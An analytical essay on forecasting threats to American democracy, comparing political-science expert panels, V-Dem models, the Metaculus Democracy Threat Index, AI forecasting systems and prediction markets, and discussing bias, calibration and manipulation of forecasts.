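The experts had already become less worried during 2024. In February of that year, they had estimated a 90% chance of a self-pardon, a 90% chance of an investigation of leading Democrats, and a 60% chance of an attempt to stay beyond the second term.

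The event at the top of the table has happened. Within weeks of taking office, Trump pardoned nearly everyone charged over the attack on the Capitol, according to Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025). This was close to certain in both the raw and adjusted forecasts, so the outcome is not evidence of whether the adjustment works.

Whether the experts correctly predicted the investigation of a leading Democrat depends on who counts as one. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) mentions the administration's prosecutions of James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, the Democratic attorney general of New York. If James is a leading Democrat, the experts were right. When the project later wrote a stricter version of the question for Metaculus, it counted only presidents, vice-presidents, top congressional leaders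 and those who had managed an impeachment of Trump. By August 2026 that version had not resolved Yes. Two AI forecasters gave it a probability above 80% because they interpreted the existing evidence more generously than the project did. The 2024 question had no resolution criteria, so anyone grading the forecast has to choose a definition afterwards.

Nearly all of these events also have until the term ends in January 2029 to happen. Before then they can come true but can't be ruled out, so a count made in December 2026 would favour whichever forecast was higher. The adjustment makes a real difference only in the middle of the table, where the two columns can be compared fairly only after the term ends.

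Questions with dates and written rules give a better early test. In February 2025 the project asked 520 political scientists about 15 political events and had Metaculus users forecast the same events under the same rules. The experts' medians were again much higher than the Metaculus forecasts, for example 51% against 20% on whether Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act before 2026, and 40% against 8% on whether he would use his constitutional power to adjourn Congress. After the pessimism adjustment, the experts' forecasts correlated with those on Metaculus at 0.66, which Bright Line Watch describes as a very close correspondence.

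That agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because correlation measures whether two sets of forecasts rise and fall together, and it can be high even when one set is far too low throughout. The two events on which the experts' adjusted forecasts differed most from Metaculus are also consistent with the adjustment pushing forecasts down too far. The experts gave lower probabilities than Metaculus that the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as FBI director and that a chamber of Congress would pass new limits on voting or voter registration during 2025. The Senate confirmed Patel soon after the survey closed, and by August 2026 a similar question about new voting restrictions, covering both 2025 and 2026, had resolved Yes. Timing may partly explain the difference over Patel, since most experts answered in the first few days, before his confirmation looked likely, while Metaculus users forecast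 throughout the period.

### A correction learned in other years

Trump was out of office for most of the years from which Little's events come. A curve fitted to those years mainly shows how often the panel's fears came true when the person they mostly concerned could not give orders to the Justice Department. If such events are now more common, the same median forecast should indicate a higher probability than the curve suggests.

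The size of the error depends on how much more common they have become. Suppose that events of this sort used to happen 22% of the time and now happen 40% of the time, and that the experts respond to warning signs exactly as before. Bayes' rule then multiplies the adjusted odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old:

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.22/0.78} \approx 2.4$$

A median of 70% should then become 62%, not the 41% that the old curve gives. A median of 50% should become 28%, not 14%. If a decision depends on whether the risk is above 50%, the old curve would give the wrong answer on the board for generals.

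The 40% is a made-up figure, and the real rate is still unknown. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events (30%) that the US Democracy Threat Index tracks for 2025 and 2026 had happened, with more than four months left. But Bright Line Watch wrote the index's questions differently from the older ones, and four of the 11 events had happened before the index opened. These results suggest a higher rate but don't establish one.

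In the Niskanen Center podcast *Threats to democracy in the 2nd Trump administration*, Brendan Nyhan of Bright Line Watch discussed evidence that experts had been too pessimistic about the likelihood of bad actions in Trump's first term. The interviewer then admitted to having been "perhaps a bit premature" in declaring most American institutions resilient when the two had last spoken, just before 6 January 2021. Correcting the experts' estimates for pessimism would have encouraged the same mistake.

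The adjustment barely changes medians above about 90%, so it does little harm where the experts are most alarmed. It is riskier for events that experts consider more likely than not but aren't sure about. Warnings about those events would be the most useful, because people can still do something about them. Bright Line Watch publishes the raw median beside the adjusted one, which at least lets readers see how much the adjustment lowers the estimate.

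### Have the raters become harsher?

The panel also predicts its own ratings. In November 2024 it rated American democracy 67 out of 100 and expected to rate it 53 in 2027. The rating fell to 55 by February 2025 and to 53 by April, two years early, before recovering to 60 in July 2026. By this measure, the experts had been too optimistic about the first months of the term. But the same group made the forecast and rated the outcome, so the ratings can confirm the forecast only if the raters' standards didn't change.

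The debate over whether experts' standards stay constant began with global ratings of democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng divide measures of democracy into objective and subjective ones. A measure is objective if qualified people with the same information would give the same answer, as they would for the winner's share of the vote. Whether an election was "free and fair" is subjective because it takes judgement. Studies that find a global decline in democracy rely largely on subjective measures, including ratings by V-Dem's experts, whom the project calls coders.

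V-Dem usually has five to ten coders for each country and question. They typically differ from their average by 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost one point on a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are consistently harsh or lenient. In simplified form, coder $i$'s rating in year $t$ is

$$\text{rating} = D_t + h_i + b_t$$

where $D_t$ is the true level of democracy, $h_i$ is that coder's personal harshness, and $b_t$ is a shift in everybody's standards in that year. The model estimates $h_i$ by comparing coders, but it assumes that $b_t$ is always zero. If all coders become stricter together, say because they have read a great deal about Hungary, the model records their new mood as a fall in $D_t$.

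Little and Meng therefore looked for democratic decline in measures that require little judgement, mostly between 1980 and 2021. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s. Winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen in recent years. Constitutional limits on executives have held steady or become slightly stronger, and leaders have not evaded term limits more often. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists have been killed for their work.

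They offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the ratings. Coders may have become more pessimistic, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that don't show up in such counts. They think coder bias explains at least some of the gap, and they put the burden of proof on those who say democracy is declining. They do believe that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic.

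Their evidence is a good reason to distrust a small drop in a world average, but objective measures such as turnover at elections have a serious weakness as a warning, because they may not change until years after the damage is done. A governing party that captures the courts and the broadcasters this year may not face an election for three more, and its opponents may still win that one. A reader who wants earlier warning has to rely partly on judgement and accept the bias that comes with it.

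Knutsen and colleagues replied that using experts on each country may reduce bias. Little's results give this some support, since scholars of American politics made the best forecasts about America, but their error was still large, at almost 20 points.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues looked for the bias within Bright Line Watch's data. They acknowledge their stake in the answer: "if there is a problem here, we might be a part of it." If alarmed experts were more eager to take part, frequent respondents should rate democracy lower than occasional ones, but the data showed no such pattern. (Little cites this work as showing that frequent respondents are less pessimistic, but it did not find that.) If alarming news coverage made experts gloomy, heavy Twitter users should rate democracy lower, but in October 2022 the average rating was 65 among non-users, 68 among those who read Twitter without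 often posting about democracy, and 66 among those who posted about it every week.

They also asked 544 of their experts about V-Dem, using questions they designed with Little and Meng. Experts whom V-Dem had invited to be coders rated 12 of 13 countries higher than the rest did, and those willing to take part rated all 13 higher. Over the same years, the panel rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did.

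These comparisons are all between groups at the same time. They make it unlikely that V-Dem or Bright Line Watch recruits unusually gloomy people, but they can't detect a shift across the whole profession ($b_t$ in the formula), which is what Little and Meng suspect. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also agree with Little and Meng that the average country's score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy has hardly moved since 1990, and that the most alarming recent claims come from weighting countries by population, so that India's decline outweighs improvements in many small states.

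A change in the experts' standards is a poor explanation for the whole fall in US ratings in 2025. The panel's average rating dropped 12 points in under three months, more than twice the five-point gap between the full panel and its well-calibrated members. Some of the Republican public noticed a change too. The share of Republicans who thought investigations of officials were free of political influence fell by 12 points between November 2024 and February 2025, although Bright Line Watch allows that some may have been thinking of the Biden administration.

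The global picture is less settled. Nord and colleagues counted 44 autocratizing countries in 2025, a year that Little and Meng's data do not cover. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), the Economist Intelligence Unit, which scores 167 countries, found that global democracy was stabilising that year but warned of backsliding in the United States.

### Forecasting the next downgrade

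V-Dem's researchers have also tried to predict which countries will decline next. They sort countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies, and call a fall to a lower category from one year to the next an adverse regime transition. A coup can cause one, as in Thailand in 2014, and so can slow erosion once it is enough to lower a country's category. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, put the base rate at roughly 4% for a country over any two-year period.

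V-Dem's *V-Forecast* averages the forecasts of three statistical models, including a random forest, that draw on more than 400 variables. Most of these are V-Dem's ratings, and the others include income, population, ethnic power-sharing, armed conflict and Powell and Thyne's coup data. To test the method, the team trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009, used 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added a year and repeated the exercise. The average result for 2010 to 2019 was an AUC-ROC of 0.85 and an AUC-PR of 0.45, compared with an AUC-PR of 0.04 for guessing.

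That AUC-PR is about eleven times the score for random guessing, compared with about four times for the coup model described earlier. V-Dem (2019) gives results for one period, 2017 and 2018. Five of the ten countries with the highest estimated risk had a transition, so the list gave one false alarm for every hit, whereas the coup model gave about 20. The list still missed nine of the period's 14 transitions.

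The team's simulations had put the most likely number of transitions among the ten countries at three, with a 14% chance of five or more. Across all 169 countries, a 4% base rate would have produced about seven transitions, half the number that occurred. A method that relied on past decades may have understated the dangers abroad while American experts were overstating them at home, though one two-year period is too little evidence to be sure.

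Some of the transitions reflected very small changes. Albania counted because its score on one component fell from 0.80 to 0.79, just below the threshold for a liberal democracy. V-Dem acknowledges that such a country could move back and forth across the threshold, and contrasts it with Togo, where the government had banned protests and imprisoned opponents. A model can score well partly by identifying countries that are close to a threshold.

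The dispute over coders matters even more for these forecasts, because V-Dem's coders supply most of the data that goes into them and their later ratings decide whether the forecasts came true. If the coders were becoming gloomier about a country, the model could detect the trend and correctly predict a downgrade even though nothing in the country had changed. A good test score therefore shows that the method can predict V-Dem's ratings, but whether it can predict the loss of democracy depends on how accurate those ratings are.

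V-Dem's forecasts for 2019 and 2020, made in advance, ranked the Philippines, Fiji, Mali, Hungary and Guatemala highest. V-Dem put the chance of at least two transitions among the top ten countries at 75%. By V-Dem's own ratings, the forecast succeeded for Hungary, which the next annual report classed as an autocracy, the first in the European Union, as Democracy Without Borders noted. That result was not much of a surprise, since V-Dem had already described Viktor Orbán's attacks on judges and the press when it published the forecast.

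Most countries below the top of the list have similar risk scores. Ferrari (2020), in *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, reports that three-quarters of the scores lay between 3.8% and 5.6%. Nicaragua stood out at 10%, its highest since 2011, after police killed protesters and the electoral council barred opposition parties. Its score was more than twice the base rate, but anyone following the news from Nicaragua would already have been worried. The project's public dashboard has forecasts only up to 2022 and 2023.

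## What happened when experts, crowds and AI systems forecast the same threats to US democracy

The US Democracy Threat Index depends less on raters' judgement than V-Dem's forecasts do, because it is built on events that anyone can look up, such as whether the government has sent a citizen to a prison abroad. Political scientists, Metaculus users and several AI systems have forecast some of the same events, so their forecasts can be compared directly.

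### An average of 39 probabilities

Bright Line Watch picked 39 events in six areas, according to Metaculus (2025): electoral integrity, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, checks and balances, and the integrity of information. Forecasters give one probability for 2025–2026 and another for 2027–2028. Metaculus also looked up which of the events had happened in 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. For each open question, the site takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. The index for a period is the plain average over its $n$ questions:

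$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the crowd's probability for event $i$ while the question is open. It becomes 1 if the event happens and 0 if the period ends without it.

The first questions opened in early September 2025, and Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) described the index that October. The formal launch came on 11 December with a $10,000 prize pool, of which $7,500 rewards accuracy and $2,500 goes to forecasts recorded on the dates of Bright Line Watch's surveys.

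The index for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in November and December 2025, then fell and settled at 39% by about the middle of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. Scott Alexander suggests there that smooth elections in November, which Trump's preferred candidates lost, and a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James reassured forecasters. That may be right, but the fall began in mid-December, just as the prize money arrived. Metaculus' *Will no debates be held between the actual or presumptive presidential nominees* (2025), one of the original questions, had three forecasters soon after it opened, and by June 2026 a typical question had about 90. Some of the drop could have come from a larger and more careful crowd replacing a small early one.

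The average also gives every event the same weight. If an admiral runs for Congress too soon after leaving the service, the probability for that question goes from 7% to 100% and the 2025–2026 index rises by about two and a half points. The index rises by about the same amount if the president suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. An increase in that risk from 5% to 20% would be alarming, but it would raise the index by only 0.4 points. Anyone watching for a seizure of power should therefore follow individual questions and mostly ignore the average.

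### Eleven events by August 2026

By August 2026, Bright Line Watch counted 11 of 37 events for 2025–2026 as having happened. According to Metaculus's rulings, at least ten people affiliated with Trump had received pardons or commutations, the White House had directed agencies against three or more prominent critics, and the government had opened formal investigations of at least five leading universities. The government had also tried to revoke a naturalized citizen's citizenship over conduct after naturalization. Senior Justice Department officials had overridden normal procedures both to pursue the president's opponents and to protect his side. A court had held part of the executive branch in contempt, attackers had murdered or tried to murder at least two judges or legislators, and Congress had passed new limits on voting or registration.

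The 37 questions seem to include three about presidential elections, which Metaculus annulled for 2025–2026 because no presidential election falls in those years. Without them the count is 11 of 34, or 32%, and the remaining 23 match the number of questions still open in August.

Five of the seven events that Metaculus resolved after the December launch were the five the crowd had rated most likely, so the crowd did well at separating likelier events from less likely ones. Its calibration can't be judged until January 2027, because most questions can resolve Yes at any time but can't resolve No until the forecast period ends.

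The other two were the events forecast at 7% and 13%, and in both cases the crowd had missed something that had already happened. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral and head of the Navy Reserve, filed to run for the House of Representatives on 20 January 2026. She had left active duty less than six months earlier, so her filing met the criteria for a senior military leader joining an election campaign. In June, Metaculus' *Will an active duty U.S. senior military leader join an election campaign* was still open, with 87 forecasters. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, found the filing in July and put the probability at 100% and 99%. A third, Mantic, put it at 24% and did not mention Lacore.

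The 13% was the probability that a cabinet agency would award a benefit worth $100 million to a firm that had spent $1 million on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security had given GEO Group a contract of more than $100 million without competition, after the company donated $1 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. FutureSearch cited the contract and put the probability at 92%, and Metaculus then resolved the question as Yes.

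A human crowd probably missed these because the prizes were small. The prize pool comes to less than $130 for each forecast when spread over 39 questions and two periods. That gives people little reason to read candidates' filings or procurement notices every month, which an AI system can do for a few dollars. When Alexander tried FutureSearch on an unrelated question for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it answered in five minutes for $8 and cited 212 sources.

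The AI systems also exposed a badly written question about whether the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would approve a large merger after a payment to a group linked to the president. Preseen and FutureSearch identified past deals that might qualify, such as Capital One's purchase of Discover. Metaculus then checked the criteria, found that they misdescribed what the two agencies do in mergers, and annulled the question.

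### Six questions that everyone answered

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists six of the index's questions, with the same fine print that Metaculus users see. It adjusted the experts' medians for their past pessimism and compared them with forecasts from the Metaculus crowd and the three AI systems. The forecasts date from 16 June (Mantic) to 11 August (Metaculus), so some forecasters had up to eight weeks more news than others (Bright Line Watch, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026).

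| Event | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Suspension of habeas corpus, 2027–2028 | 4% to 11% from everyone |
| Blocking or removal of a nominee for statewide office from the ballot, 2025–2026 | 2% to 5% from everyone |
| Espionage Act charges against a journalist, 2027–2028 | 13% to 30% from everyone |
| Justice Department investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent, 2027–2028 | 46% to 61% from everyone |
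| Refusal to concede by two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator, 2026 | Experts 14%, crowd 17%, Preseen 26%, FutureSearch 37%, Mantic 42% |
| Order from the president or another official that federal law enforcement not enforce a court ruling, 2027–2028 | Crowd 45%, everyone else 11% to 24% |

The agreement on habeas corpus is the most useful result for anyone worried about a self-coup. It suggests a risk of about one in fifteen over two years, which is too low to expect the event but high enough to justify a legal plan. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasters were independent, but the Metaculus numbers are public, and AI systems that search the web may well have seen them.

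Metaculus users had also forecast other events close to a seizure of power. In mid-2026 they gave a 40% chance that the president would invoke the Insurrection Act in 2027–2028 and a 15% chance that a court would block an election result because of fraud in the same period. For the 2028 election, they gave a 40% chance that the losing presidential candidate would refuse to concede before the electors meet and a 5% chance that a state would fail to submit its electoral votes on time, according to the related questions on Metaculus' *3 senate or governor races hold no debates in these years*.

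Because an attempt can fail, Bright Line Watch also asked the experts to assume that each of the six events had happened and to estimate what would follow. If losing candidates refused to concede in 2026, the experts gave a 27% chance that the winner of the first such race would not be in office by the end of January 2027. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of refusals gives about a 4% chance that both would happen. If the president announced a suspension of habeas corpus, they gave a 60% chance that it would take effect for at least a day. If the department investigated or prosecuted a leading opponent, they gave a 79% chance of charges and a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030.

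These second-stage figures are less reliable than the first-stage ones. Bright Line Watch has no past answers of this kind to correct them with, and it expects that they are too pessimistic as well. People and AI systems also find it hard to keep the assumption in mind, and FutureSearch explicitly dropped it in one of its written explanations.

### Why the crowd and the AI systems agreed about 2027 but not about 2026

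Across the whole index, the crowd's forecasts correlated with the median forecast of the three AI systems at 0.88 for 2027–2028, but at only 0.30 for 2025–2026.

Bright Line Watch's explanation is that many of the differences over 2025–2026 were about whether something in the past already met the criteria. Nothing had happened yet in 2027–2028, so forecasters had only the future to disagree about. Let $q$ be the chance that Metaculus would rule that a past event counts, and $r$ the chance that a new event happens before the deadline. The right forecast is then

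$$p = q + (1-q)\,r$$

Suppose two forecasters have the same view of American politics and both think $r$ is 10%. One has not heard of any event that might count and forecasts 10%. The other has found one, thinks there is an 80% chance that it counts, and forecasts 82%.

The clearest example in the index concerns anti-SLAPP laws, which protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. The full question is whether any state, or Washington, D.C., will no longer have an anti-SLAPP law that it used to have. Its short title on Metaculus is about "any US state having no anti-SLAPP law", which is a different question. The crowd gave 3% and Mantic 5%, while Preseen gave 98% and FutureSearch 61%. On whether the administration would alter or delay the release of a major economic statistic, the crowd gave 25% and FutureSearch 85%. The AI systems disagreed about, among other things, whether a delay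 caused by a government shutdown counts. Bright Line Watch judged the evidence too weak to resolve either question as Yes.

Wording doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two correlations cover different sets of events. Most of the likely events had already happened and dropped out of the 2025–2026 comparison, leaving mostly low forecasts, and correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow range. When Bright Line Watch dropped the same events from the 2027–2028 list, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.65. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.65 for 2027–2028, and wording probably explains much of that difference.

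Doubts about what counts may have affected the crowd's numbers too. On 11 August, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent in the 142 days left in 2026, and a 53% chance that it would do so in 2027–2028. If the risk is constant within each period, the first figure implies a daily risk about four times as high as the second. Perhaps forecasters expected an announcement within weeks. They may also have thought Metaculus might accept a case that already existed, which is how Preseen and FutureSearch had read the evidence.

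The AI systems also differed from each other. FutureSearch's forecasts for 2027–2028 averaged 42%, Mantic's 34% and Preseen's 31%. This 11-point spread is wider than the fall in the index that Alexander set out to explain. Their written explanations show one reason. To estimate the chance that the government would prosecute its opponents, a forecaster could use the record since Watergate or only that of 2025 and 2026, which give very different base rates. The crowd forecasting African coups had the same difficulty choosing between the 2010s and the 2020s.

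### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 tested several of these forecasts. In July, 82% of Bright Line Watch's experts were confident that votes nationwide would be counted as voters intended. But 41% of the experts said the country had unfairly tilted elections and weak checks on power, while 55% said its elections were free and fair but its checks on power only moderate.

In September, the political scientist Frances Lee predicted a normal midterm and called this "falsifiable optimism". After the election, Lee said in Sides and Lee's *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (2026) that the prediction had been too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, the party in power lost despite redrawn districts, and voters punished an unpopular president as they usually do. Langfitt's *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*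 (2026) reports that political scientists interviewed by NPR also thought democracy had done well. The result counts against the 41%, although a governing party can lose even an election tilted in its favor if it is unpopular enough.

The concession question was a good test. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) cites a Wired report that candidates and activists who had spent months predicting a rigged vote seemed to be accepting heavy defeats. But *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026), also from Political Wire, quotes the New York Times as suggesting that failing to concede was becoming more common than ever. Both can be true, since many losers now skip or delay the customary phone call without disputing the result.

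In Alabama, the Democrat Doug Jones would not concede the governor's race on election night (Everett 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*). In Alaska, the Republican senator Dan Sullivan held out much longer. The Associated Press called the race for Mary Peltola on 17 November, and the state certified the result on the 23rd. Sullivan accepted it the next day while pointing to investigations that were still open (Hanson 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*). Whether either man "refused to concede" depends on the deadline for conceding. The index's question about presidential candidates sets the deadline at the meeting of the electors. The title of the question about governors and senators gives no deadline, so the answer depends on the detailed resolution rules.

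After Sullivan conceded, the question looked likely to resolve No, which would give squared errors of 0.02 for the adjusted experts, 0.03 for the crowd, 0.07 for Preseen, 0.14 for FutureSearch and 0.18 for Mantic. That would be only slight evidence that the humans forecast better, because this is one question and an event with a true chance of 37% still fails to happen most of the time.

Events in Alaska also exposed a weakness in the index. The Trump administration sued to block certification of Peltola's victory and then abandoned the suit, according to Hutzler (2026), in *GOP's Sullivan concedes Senate race after Alaska certifies Peltola's win*. The relevant question in the index is whether a court will block an election result because of fraud, and in mid-2026 the crowd gave that a 9% chance for 2025–2026. The forecast looks sound, since no court blocked the Alaska result. But while some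 of the index's questions cover attempts, others, including this one, cover only successes. It therefore missed a warning sign, a federal attempt to stop a state from certifying a Senate seat that the president's party had lost.

In a question outside the index, Metaculus users also forecast how Bright Line Watch's experts will rate American democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. For the end of 2025, Metaculus forecast 50 and Mantic 52. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the experts' rating was 60 in late December and 56 after US forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January. Both ratings were higher than the crowd expected, even though the experts overestimate the likelihood of bad events. For the end of 2026, the crowd forecast 51, while Mantic and FutureSearch each forecast 56. The experts' rating in July was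 60. Bright Line Watch thinks the opposition's wins in November 2025 may have lifted the ratings that winter, so a fall to 51 after the 2026 midterms would be surprising.

### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus also runs contests between AI systems and paid professionals, and scores both on the same questions. If the AI team gave probability $p$ to what happened and the professionals gave $q$, the AI team's score on that question is

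$$100 \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

A score of zero means that the AI team and the professionals did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, so it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 its average was −1.25. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the average was −0.26 in the summer round, a difference of about a quarter of one per cent. If the teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

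The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. The team result also depends on which AI systems are included. The team of the ten best scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.

In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, an ordinary Claude model with a news search came 33rd among more than 1,100 people in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Preseen's system, which guides a model through a long research process, came third. In the summer Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places by late August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time any had won, AFP reported. Luck plays a large part in a contest of about 50 questions, and Preseen rose from 40th partway through the summer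 to eighth by 19 August.

Whether human forecasters still outperform AI systems, and by how much, is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, replied in *Not So Fast* that language models had not matched its forecasters in client work, though it acknowledged that the sample was small. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 entrants scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

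For threats to democracy, the forecasting period matters more than whether AI systems or professionals are narrowly ahead. The questions in their spring contest all resolved within about five months (Metaculus, 2026), while most of the index's questions run for two years. Alexander trusts AI forecasters on elections and wars in the coming year but is less sure about long-term, society-wide or very strange events, and a self-coup in the United States would arguably be all three.

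### Who writes the questions

Bright Line Watch's choice of events affects the index before anyone makes a forecast. Alexander's example is the phrase "a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president". Buying a politician's crypto token has so far been a way of paying Republicans, so including it makes Republican corruption easier to detect. Leaving it out would have made that corruption harder to detect, and nobody can prove that Bright Line Watch searched equally hard for ways Democrats might be bought.

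Some Astral Codex Ten readers wanted a question about noncitizens voting. Another said that election officials sometimes have good legal reasons to remove an opponent from the ballot, and recalled a residency case in a county race. *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, a conservative commentary from Liberty Nation, notes that Media Bias/Fact Check rates Bright Line Watch as left of center.

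The list is less one-sided than its harshest critics suggest. One reader complained that it ignores the prosecution of presidential candidates, and another replied that a similar question had already resolved Yes for 2023–2024, presumably because of the indictments of Trump. Alexander also expects the bias to matter less over time. If the questions stay fixed, a list that reflects the worries of 2025 will match the politics of 2035 less closely, whoever is in power.

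### Counted years and forecast years

The same bias makes the back-filled years a poor baseline. Bright Line Watch wrote the questions in 2025, when some of the events were already news, and people who list their current worries will find fewer of them in earlier years. A lower value for 2021–2022 could mean that democracy was healthier then, or only that nobody wrote questions about the worries of 2021.

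The earlier years are also counts of what happened, whereas the 2027–2028 figure is a forecast. The 2025–2026 figure is a mixture, and by August the 11 events that had happened accounted for about 30 of its points. The forecast part shrinks as the deadline approaches, even if the estimated daily risk stays the same. A crowd that gave an event a 40% chance on 1 January, and never changed its estimate of the daily risk, should have given it 18% by 11 August. Bright Line Watch corrected for this and found that most forecasts had hardly changed since January, with the exception of the investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent, which had become more likely.

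The set of questions also changes between periods, because those about presidential elections apply only to 2023–2024 and 2027–2028. Three of them had forecasts of 40%, 8% and 5% for 2027–2028, and leaving them out would raise an index of 39% to about 41%. The cleanest comparison will be between the forecast for 2027–2028 and what happens in those years, because Bright Line Watch wrote all the questions before that period began.

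### Flooding the crowd

Because Metaculus users don't risk money, a hundred angry partisans could sign up and answer 99% to everything. Alexander raised this with the site's staff, who said that their security was good and that a median is harder to move than an average.

The claim that medians resist manipulation is correct up to a point. Suppose that 90 honest users have forecasts centred on 10%, and ten partisans enter 99%. The average jumps to about 19%, while the median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the honest forecasts. If 90 partisans joined instead of ten, they would control the median. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which increases newcomers' influence. If a new forecast counted three times as much as a typical old one, 30 partisans would be enough.

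According to the list published by Bright Line Watch, one question in the index is whether prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket will imply a chance above 20% that a major party nominates a president who has already won twice. A wealthy supporter of a third term could try to push the answer to yes by buying contracts on both sites.

So far, the index is protected mainly by how few people care enough to attack it. Alexander would like some of its questions copied to Polymarket and Kalshi, where anyone who pushed a price too high would lose money to better-informed traders. But many of the questions run until the end of 2028, which would bring back the problem of tied-up money.

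## Whether anyone can price an unlikely event years away

How far tied-up money can distort a price depends on how long traders have to wait and on what they could earn elsewhere.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within four years, and a contract on it costs 5 cents. Someone who thinks that price is too high can buy No for 95 cents and will almost certainly receive a dollar. The expected payout is 99 cents, a gain of about 4% over four years, or 1% a year. A savings account at 4% a year pays far more without risk.

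At 4% interest, a dollar grows to about $1.17 in four years. If an event four years away has a 1% chance of happening, a No contract that pays $1 is therefore worth buying only below 0.99/1.17, or about 85 cents. Yes could trade near 15 cents, fifteen times its fair price, and a saver would still have no reason to buy No.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give the general rule. Let $p$ be the price of Yes and $b$ the sum to which a dollar would grow elsewhere before the contract settles, here 1.17. A trader who puts the event's probability at $q$ stays out of the market if

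$$1 - (1-p)\,b < q < p\,b$$

At a price of 15 cents, anyone whose estimate lies between about 0.6% and 17.5% stays out of the market. At 5 cents the lower limit is negative, so even someone certain that the event won't happen should not bet against it.

By this rule, anyone who buys at 15 cents must put the chance above 17.5% or enjoy the bet for its own sake. But small disagreements bring in buyers more easily than sellers. At a price of 20 cents, someone who thinks Yes is worth 22 expects to gain 10%. Someone who thinks it is worth 18 has to put up 80 cents to bet on No and expects to gain 2.5%. In a 2012 model by the economist Werner Antweiler, this imbalance pushes low prices up and high prices down, towards 50%.

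Exchanges have responded by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi started in October 2024 at 4.05% and now pays 3.5% on positions in all its markets. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on certain markets. The table shows how high the price of Yes could be in the four-year example before a trader would gain by buying No, assuming the position keeps its value and the interest compounds.

| What the trader could earn elsewhere | No interest from the exchange | 3.5% interest | 4% interest |
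|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 15 cents | 3 cents | 1 cent |
| 10% a year | 32 cents | 25 cents | 24 cents |

Paying interest at the bank's rate solves the problem for savers, but not for people who expect to earn 10% on shares or on quicker bets. Polymarket's list of events eligible for interest includes the 2028 presidential election and the departure of Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping before 2027, but it omits the contracts that matter most here, those on coup attempts and the end of democracy. The exchange can also change the rate or cap the total it pays.

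Shorter contracts also limit overpricing. If the same 1% event had to happen within four months, Yes could trade only a little above 2 cents before buying No earned more, on average, than saving the money.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports a simulation in which prices were distorted much less than Antweiler's theory implies. Ten AI agents traded in each of 400 markets on an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. Each agent had some private evidence about that chance and could also put money into a safe or a risky investment. When the event was four days away, the final price differed from the true chance by an average of 2.0 percentage points. When it was two years away, the average error was 2.8 points, or 2.1 if positions earned interest. Antweiler's model, adapted to the same conditions, predicted a bias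 of about 6 points.

But the agents were all trying to make money, and none bought long shots out of loyalty, as some of Trump's supporters probably did after the 2020 election. Maresca also dropped the most cautious agents because they rarely traded in trial runs. Both choices probably made the simulated prices better than real ones. Paying interest had a much larger effect on participation. With a two-year wait, agents kept 17% of their wealth in the market without interest, compared with 62% with it. A market with more money in it should be harder to manipulate.

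### When the winner may not be able to collect

Market prices make unlikely events look likelier than they are, because betting against them ties up money until the contract settles. Prices for contracts on the collapse of a political order can instead be too low, because people who bet on a dictatorship may gain little if the dictator closes the exchange or if their winnings buy little afterwards.

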